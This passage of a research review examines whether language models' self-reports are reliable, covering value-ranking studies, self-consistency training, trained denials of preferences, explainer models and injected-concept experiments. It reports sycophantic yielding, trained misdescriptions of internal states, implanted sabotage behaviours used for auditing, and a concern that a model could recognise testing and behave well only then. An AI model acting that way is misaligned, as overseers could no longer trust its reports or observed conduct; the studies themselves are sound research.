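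Every model gave in to the argument more often when the prompt added that the model had written it in an earlier session. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 64% to 83%. The added statement was true, but the prompt didn't mention that the researchers had told the model to argue for that option. The model had no record of the earlier session, so it had to rely on the user's description of it.

### What models say they value and what they choose

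A model might say that it puts honesty before kindness and then praise a user's bad poem. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values from its answers. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values, worked out a second ranking from its choices and correlated the two rankings.

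The result depended heavily on which answers the researchers allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick one value from every pair, the correlation between its stated ranking and its choices was only about 0.2. When it could also answer "depends" or "equal", and the researchers ignored those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. A forced answer may not reflect any real priority, so a mismatch with behaviour doesn't always mean the model has misdescribed itself.

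But letting a model answer "depends" also makes it harder to test, because a model that always gives that answer never contradicts itself and never makes a claim specific enough to be wrong. The 24 models answered "depends" or "equal" in 48% to 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on the model. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed these answers in the dilemmas too, many models made so few clear choices that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

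In another test, the researchers put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

A model's choice in a hypothetical dilemma has no consequences for it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models whether they avoid these questions, but anyone who does could compare the models' answers with their choices.

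They also cite research that found models state nearly identical values but often don't act on them. If every model describes its values in the same way, the descriptions can't reflect how the models differ. A useful test would be whether another model's stated ranking predicts Llama's choices as well as Llama's own does. If it does, even a correlation of 0.7 would be weak evidence that Llama knows itself.

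### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers normally reward each answer separately, so a contradiction between two conversations costs the model nothing. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose rewarding groups of related answers. In its simplest form, the goal is to maximise

average of φ(question 1, answer 1, question 2, answer 2)

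where φ is 0 if the two answers fit together as they should and −1 if they don't. To train self-description, the developer asks one question directly and uses the other to ask the model how it would answer. For example, a model that says it would keep a correct answer under pressure, and then gives it up when a user objects, scores −1.

One case study tests for sycophancy. Two prompts ask the same question but suggest that the user holds different beliefs, and the model loses a point if its answers differ. A developer can score the model this way without knowing the right answer.

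Another test concerns written reasoning. Suppose a model recommends a treatment and writes that the patient's age was the deciding factor. The developer changes the age in the prompt and asks again. If age was the deciding factor, the recommendation should change, so the model loses a point if it gives the same one. The paper treats calibration similarly, except that someone also has to grade the answers.

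The score alone doesn't determine whether a model's description or its behaviour should change. A model that falsely claims to stand firm under pressure could become consistent by admitting that it gives way or by learning to stand firm. Pres and colleagues want to use both kinds of change, the first to make descriptions more accurate and the second to improve behaviour. In this example, learning to stand firm is the better outcome. But a model that can judge its own confidence, and has been trained to say that it can't, could also become consistent by getting worse at judging it.

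If a model's behaviour changes to fit its description of itself, the two will agree, but the description wasn't an observation of how the model already behaved. A tester who measured only agreement couldn't distinguish this case from accurate self-observation, and would need to compare the behaviour with how the model acted before the training.

Pres and colleagues warn that training for consistency alone could also reward empty answers, since a model may become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They recommend combining the method with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers. They also discuss the safety objection that the easiest way for a model to be consistent everywhere may be to develop a stable representation of itself. This could help the model recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They don't consider the objection decisive, because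 a model that describes itself reliably should also be easier to oversee.

### Who is "I"?

Two statements contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each in a different conversation and some playing different characters. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that these copies, conversations and characters do not amount to a subject that lasts long enough to observe itself.

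Her argument is compatible with models having rich internal states. It starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires, connected by the right kind of cause. In her view, what connects one chatbot reply to the next is mainly the text of the conversation, and a written record isn't enough. She compares the chatbot's "I" to the "I" in a fictional character's diary, which may sound introspective even though the character doesn't exist.

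Shiller, in an article for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explains that successive replies in a chat may come from different copies of a model on different machines. This is easy to miss because chat windows look like the apps people use to message friends. He compares the service to an agency of identical scriptwriters, any of whom may write the next line. The model also processes the user's lines in the same way as the assistant's.

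A model can write a character's lines without identifying with that character. Shiller describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text about an imaginary model called Pangolin, which always answered in German. When they asked the trained model to write Pangolin's next line, it wrote in German. He thinks it was only predicting what Pangolin would say. One reader objected that a simulated human brain running on several machines could still be one person. Shiller replied that he meant only to point out differences that people should bear in mind, not to rule out a coherent person.

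When a model uses the word "I", it can refer to several things, but a statement about any of them can still be tested for truth if the statement makes clear which one "I" refers to.

| What "I" refers to | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | "My training text ends in September 2024" | Test any copy, since all of them share the weights |
| The trained character | "I rarely give up a correct answer when users object" | Run many conversations with the usual instructions |
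| The present conversation | "I picked that show because it was a hit" | Change the suspected cause and run the conversation again |

Having many copies of a model makes its consistency easier to test, because a tester can restart one conversation thirty times from the same point, which nobody can do with a person. Some apparent contradictions also disappear once it's clear whether a statement is about the assistant or a character it is playing. A model that plays a pirate in one conversation and denies ever having been to sea in another hasn't contradicted itself. But the ordinary assistant does contradict itself if it says that it never gives way and then gives way.

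This doesn't settle whether such statements count as introspection, which Zakharova thinks requires more than monitoring one's own states. She has a separate argument for people who think a subject could introspect even if it existed only while the network computed a single token. A person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. But when Gemini inferred its temperature from a sentence about elephants, it could have made the same judgement about another model's sentence, so it could have been wrong about whose temperature it was.

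That objection works well against inferences from visible text, but less well against reports of injected concepts, which leave no trace in the text. But Lederman and Mahowald's experiments with Qwen3-235B suggested that models may confuse themselves with others even when reporting injected concepts.

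## Can training make self-observations more reliable?

Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 60 prefer writing about the sea and 40 have no preferences. The developer trains all of them to say "I have no preferences", and 40 are right. After a change of policy, the developer trains them all to say "I have preferences", and 60 are right. The answers are now more accurate but no more informative. Tracking is 0 under both policies because models with the preference give the same answer as models without it.

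### Trained denials

Real companies also seem to differ in what they train models to say about their inner lives. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often 115 models deny having preferences or experiences, using about 40 conversations with each. DeTure asked each model which creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment", then had it respond to that prompt. The model then described what its thinking had been like as it wrote, and rated it on 16 scales such as cool to warm and automatic to intentional. Other models judged whether the replies to the opening question and the closing survey contained denials.

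At each of these two points, 84 of the 115 models denied something in at most a quarter of their conversations. The models that did so more often tended to come from the same developers.

| Model | Denied when choosing a prompt | Denied in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 family (Alibaba) | 82–95% | 82–95% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 2.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 50% |
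| Llama family (Meta) | Near zero | Near zero |

Qwen and Llama are similar kinds of network, and there is no obvious reason why one would have preferences and the other wouldn't. More likely, their developers rewarded different answers, although DeTure inferred this from the pattern and didn't examine how the models were trained. GPT-5.1's answers also changed within a single conversation, so they depend heavily on the question.

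DeTure argues that the denials misrepresent the models, because a model contradicts itself if it says it has no preferences and then picks a prompt. But DeTure had told the models to pick something, which a random number generator could also do. A preference should show up as a tendency to make the same kind of choice in many conversations. DeTure also found that models which denied having preferences chose subjects like thresholds, archives and lost memories, and interprets these choices as disguised writing about consciousness. But that list has no comparison group, and these models chose openly consciousness-themed prompts less often than the others did (31% against 53%).

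DeTure accepts that the benchmark measures whether a model's statements are coherent, not whether they are accurate, since nobody knows which of these models, if any, have experiences. So Llama's low score doesn't show that it has an inner life, or that it is more honest than Qwen. The opening question assumes that the model enjoys things, and an agreeable model will answer as if it does. If a company trained its models to describe rich feelings regardless of what was going on inside them, they would get the best possible score, but their descriptions would be as uninformative as Qwen's denials.

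A trained denial does more damage when the model has relevant information. For example, the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied denied injections that were clearly detectable in its activations. DeTure worries that training a model to misdescribe one aspect of itself will make it describe others less accurately. Nobody has tested this for denials of consciousness. DeTure suggests checking whether the models that deny consciousness most also give the least faithful accounts of their reasoning.

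### Explanations with an answer key

To train accurate reports, a developer needs questions with known answers that differ from case to case. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got such answers by experimenting on the network. (They are not the Li and colleagues who ran the neurofeedback tests.) They trained models to answer three kinds of question:

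- What does this feature respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
- What happens if someone replaces certain activations? For example, the model reads "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the trained model has to predict whether the answer changes to "Italy".
- What happens if part of the prompt is missing, such as a hint at the end of an exam question?

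For the questions about features, they gave the trained model, called the explainer, each feature's activation pattern as if the pattern were a word. They also trained other models as explainers on the same examples. The table shows how well each explainer described Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column gives a judge model's rating of how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions. The last column gives scores on a harder test, in which explainers trained only on single features had to describe complete sets of activations. These scores measure how well the descriptions predicted the activations, with 100 being perfect.

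| Explainer | Single features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training, best of five attempts | 40 | 43 |

Llama 3.1 8B outperformed the unrelated Qwen model. On complete activations, it also outperformed a much larger Llama model. It learned faster than Qwen as well. With 0.8% of the training examples, it reached 71% of its final score on single features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. Learning from fewer examples is useful because reference descriptions take a lot of resources to produce.

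But the close relative did just as well, so the advantage isn't exclusive to the model itself. It seems to come from how similarly two networks represent things. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 64 on single features until the researchers helped it convert the smaller model's activations into its own format.

After training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted a hint's effect on its own answer 83% of the time, compared with 9% before. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same examples, predicted Qwen's answers 58% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when small models predicted how edits to a prompt would affect them, but the tasks differ. To say what it would answer without the hint, Qwen only has to work out its answer to the exam question, which it could do by simulating itself. Predicting how often an edit would change something in a long reply is much harder to do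 that way.

Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained only the explainer. When the explainer began as a copy of the original, it learned to describe itself as it was before training. Training could have changed its behaviour, so its explanations might not describe how it behaves now.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour it had been trained to explain. If the model had merely memorised its training examples, its explanations would have fitted the behaviour in those examples better. But the effect appeared only when the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour throughout training.

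### Training small models to locate an injection

*Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) notes that Lindsey thought a little introspection training might help models detect injected concepts. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers have since trained models to report injected concepts that were not in the training examples.

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain first needed a suitable test to train on. An injection made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so training it to say "yes" after an injection could have rewarded only that bias.

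They therefore used two tests in which saying "yes" doesn't help. In the location test, as in Rubin and colleagues' experiment, the model has to name the sentence with the injection. The researchers repeat each list with the injection in every position, so favoring a particular sentence number doesn't help either. In the strength test, they inject a concept into two sentences at different strengths and ask which injection is stronger. They then swap the strengths and ask again, so a model that always answers "sentence 1" scores 50%.

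Before special training, larger models generally did better. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters located the injection among five sentences at most 20%, about 65% and about 88% of the time, respectively. Guessing would give 20%. On the strength test with abstract concepts, Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters scored about 85%, 90% and 95%. These results are from the best layer and strength for each model, so they show performance under favourable conditions.

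Hahami and colleagues then trained the Llama models on the location test with ten sentences, varying the layer and strength of the injection. The next table averages results over many layers and strengths, including some that work poorly for a given model, which is why the larger models score so low before training.

| Llama model | Location, before | Location, after | Strength, before | Strength, after |
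|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Guessing | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The smallest model improved most on the location test, and its score depended heavily on variety in the training. The score rose only to 28.2% when the researchers always injected at the same layer, and reached only 14.9% when they used random noise instead of concepts.

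Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to the strength test, which they hadn't trained the models on. In a version of the training where the model also had to name the concept, the smallest model's strength score rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, a large gain that still left it at about the 50% expected from guessing. At its best setting, the trained model got every comparison right, while the untrained one never got above 49.9%, so something carried over under good conditions. The two tasks are similar, though, and a model that has learned to point to the disturbed sentence may also point to the more disturbed of two.

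### Reports that bypass the state

Training rewards a correct report however the model arrives at it, so the model can learn to rely on a cue in the text that usually accompanies the internal state it is supposed to report. This is one form of the problem that *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* describes.

Suppose a developer wants a model to report whether an internal signal of uncertainty is high or low. The signal is normally low when someone asks for the capital of France and high when someone asks for the birthday of a minor composer. The model could get every report right by learning to say "I'm unsure" when a question is obscure, without detecting the signal. To prevent this, the developer can alter the model's activations so that the signal is sometimes high for the easy question and low for the hard one, then reward the answer that matches the signal.

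| Text | Signal low | Signal high |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | "I'm sure" (ordinary case) | "I'm unsure" (altered activations) |
| "When was this minor composer born?" | "I'm sure" (altered activations) | "I'm unsure" (ordinary case) |

A model that relies on the text gives the same answer all the way along a row, so it gets both ordinary cases right and both altered cases wrong. A model that relies on the signal gets all four right. If the two questions are equally common and a share s of the examples of each have altered activations, then

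accuracy from the text alone = 1 − s

The shortcut earns the full reward when no examples are altered. When 10% are altered, it still earns 90% of the reward, and the model may learn to rely on it if the signal is hard to use. When 50% are altered, the text no longer helps.

Tang, Kim and colleagues studied training of this kind in *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (2026). According to Rubin and colleagues' summary of the results, accurate reports of an internal signal can rely on other information that correlates with the signal, and training on interventions reduces this reliance. The location test works on the same principle, because the sentences stay the same and only the location of the injection changes.

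A tester should also compare answers when the state is the same but the text differs. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad kept an emotion-like change to a model's activations fixed and varied the worked examples in the prompt. In three open models, examples from a different state shifted the reports towards that state's answers. The shift was smaller when the prompt explicitly tied the report to the mechanism it was supposed to describe. A model can thus give accurate reports with one set of examples and less accurate ones with another, even though the state is the same.

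Filling in all four cells doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model could judge by the question and reverse its answer whenever its activations looked tampered with. After an alteration, it would say "I'm unsure" about the capital of France and "I'm sure" about the composer. Its answers would be correct in every cell even though it never used the uncertainty signal. This is plausible because some models can detect tampering without identifying what changed. The developer could catch the shortcut by adding decoys, which disturb the activations but not the uncertainty signal. The developer could also test questions that sound obscure but that the model happens to know well, because their wording and the signal disagree without any alteration.

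A report that passes these checks can still accompany a wrong answer, because it describes only the signal. If the developer has artificially lowered the signal for the composer's birthday, "I'm sure" describes the signal correctly, but the date may well be wrong.

### Implanting behaviours to create labels

Developers can also vary a fact about a model by training copies of it differently. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues do this to get around the shortage of self-descriptions that can be checked. They train many copies of a model, each with a behaviour they have chosen. Anthropic's examples are a copy that introduces errors when asked to correct spelling and one that mentions tidal pools in every context. The researchers then train a single adapter that makes each copy describe its own behaviour.

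Because every copy gets the same adapter, any difference between their answers to the same question must come from the copies. An adapter that had only learned what misbehaving models usually say would produce the same description for every copy. According to Anthropic, the adapters also worked on models whose behaviours and training were very different from those of the models used to train the adapters, and were more accurate with larger models and more varied training.

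A model with the adapter might keep reporting a habit after a developer had removed it, because the adapter could hold its own separate record of the habit. Someone auditing a model for hidden behaviours could tolerate some of these false alarms, since a report would at least give them something to test.

### Does a trained ability answer the sceptic?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and reply that they don't address the accident claim, which is about what models say now. Training a model to locate injections doesn't make its earlier answers any less accidental. Before training, the smallest Llama model located injections no better than chance. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* conceded from the start that developers could probably train for introspection.

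The counterfactual test doesn't depend on how a model acquired an ability. People also learn to report on themselves with help. A child learns the word "dizzy" from adults who can see the child stumbling, and can later use it correctly when nobody is watching. If a trained model's report changes with the state it describes and passes the checks for shortcuts, it is grounded. The training results are therefore evidence against the claim that a text predictor can't make grounded observations about itself, but they provide little evidence about whether an ordinary chatbot does. The reports in Atkinson and colleagues' largest Qwen model are more relevant to that question, because they became accurate without any training on reports.

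Developers can train a model to report only on facts they can already check, but they mostly want reports about facts they can't. So far, there is limited evidence that trained self-reporting extends that far. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of their three kinds of question, so success on all three doesn't show that learning one helps with another. The explainer trained on single features scored 50 when tested on complete activations, but the untrained model had already scored 43.

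Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain natural causes of odd behaviour in replies to real users. The training also made the models better at judging whether a planted hint or a user's opinion had changed their answers. They believe this is the first time that training models to explain the causes of their behaviour has carried over to such different data, since earlier improvements typically carried over only from one hint format or dataset to another. However, the smaller model had no advantage over an equally trained observer, so the training may simply have improved general understanding of what sways chatbots.

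To show that self-observation itself generalizes, a study would need to ask about a kind of fact the training never covered, change that fact without changing the text, and compare the model with an observer trained on the same examples. Such comparisons are rare. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that when studies of altered activations include an observer, it usually either reads only the input or is the same altered model answering about someone else.

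Models that deny having preferences would be a good test case for this. A researcher could take a model that always says it has none, train 100 copies to prefer writing about the sea, using examples that never mention preferences, and train another 100 for equally long without giving them a preference. Both groups would then learn to locate injected concepts, with no training on questions about preferences. If the copies with the preference became more likely to report it and the others went on denying they had one, learning to report one kind of internal fact would have made the model better at reporting another. If all 200 began to claim preferences, the training would only have changed the answer that every copy gives, whether or not it has the preference.
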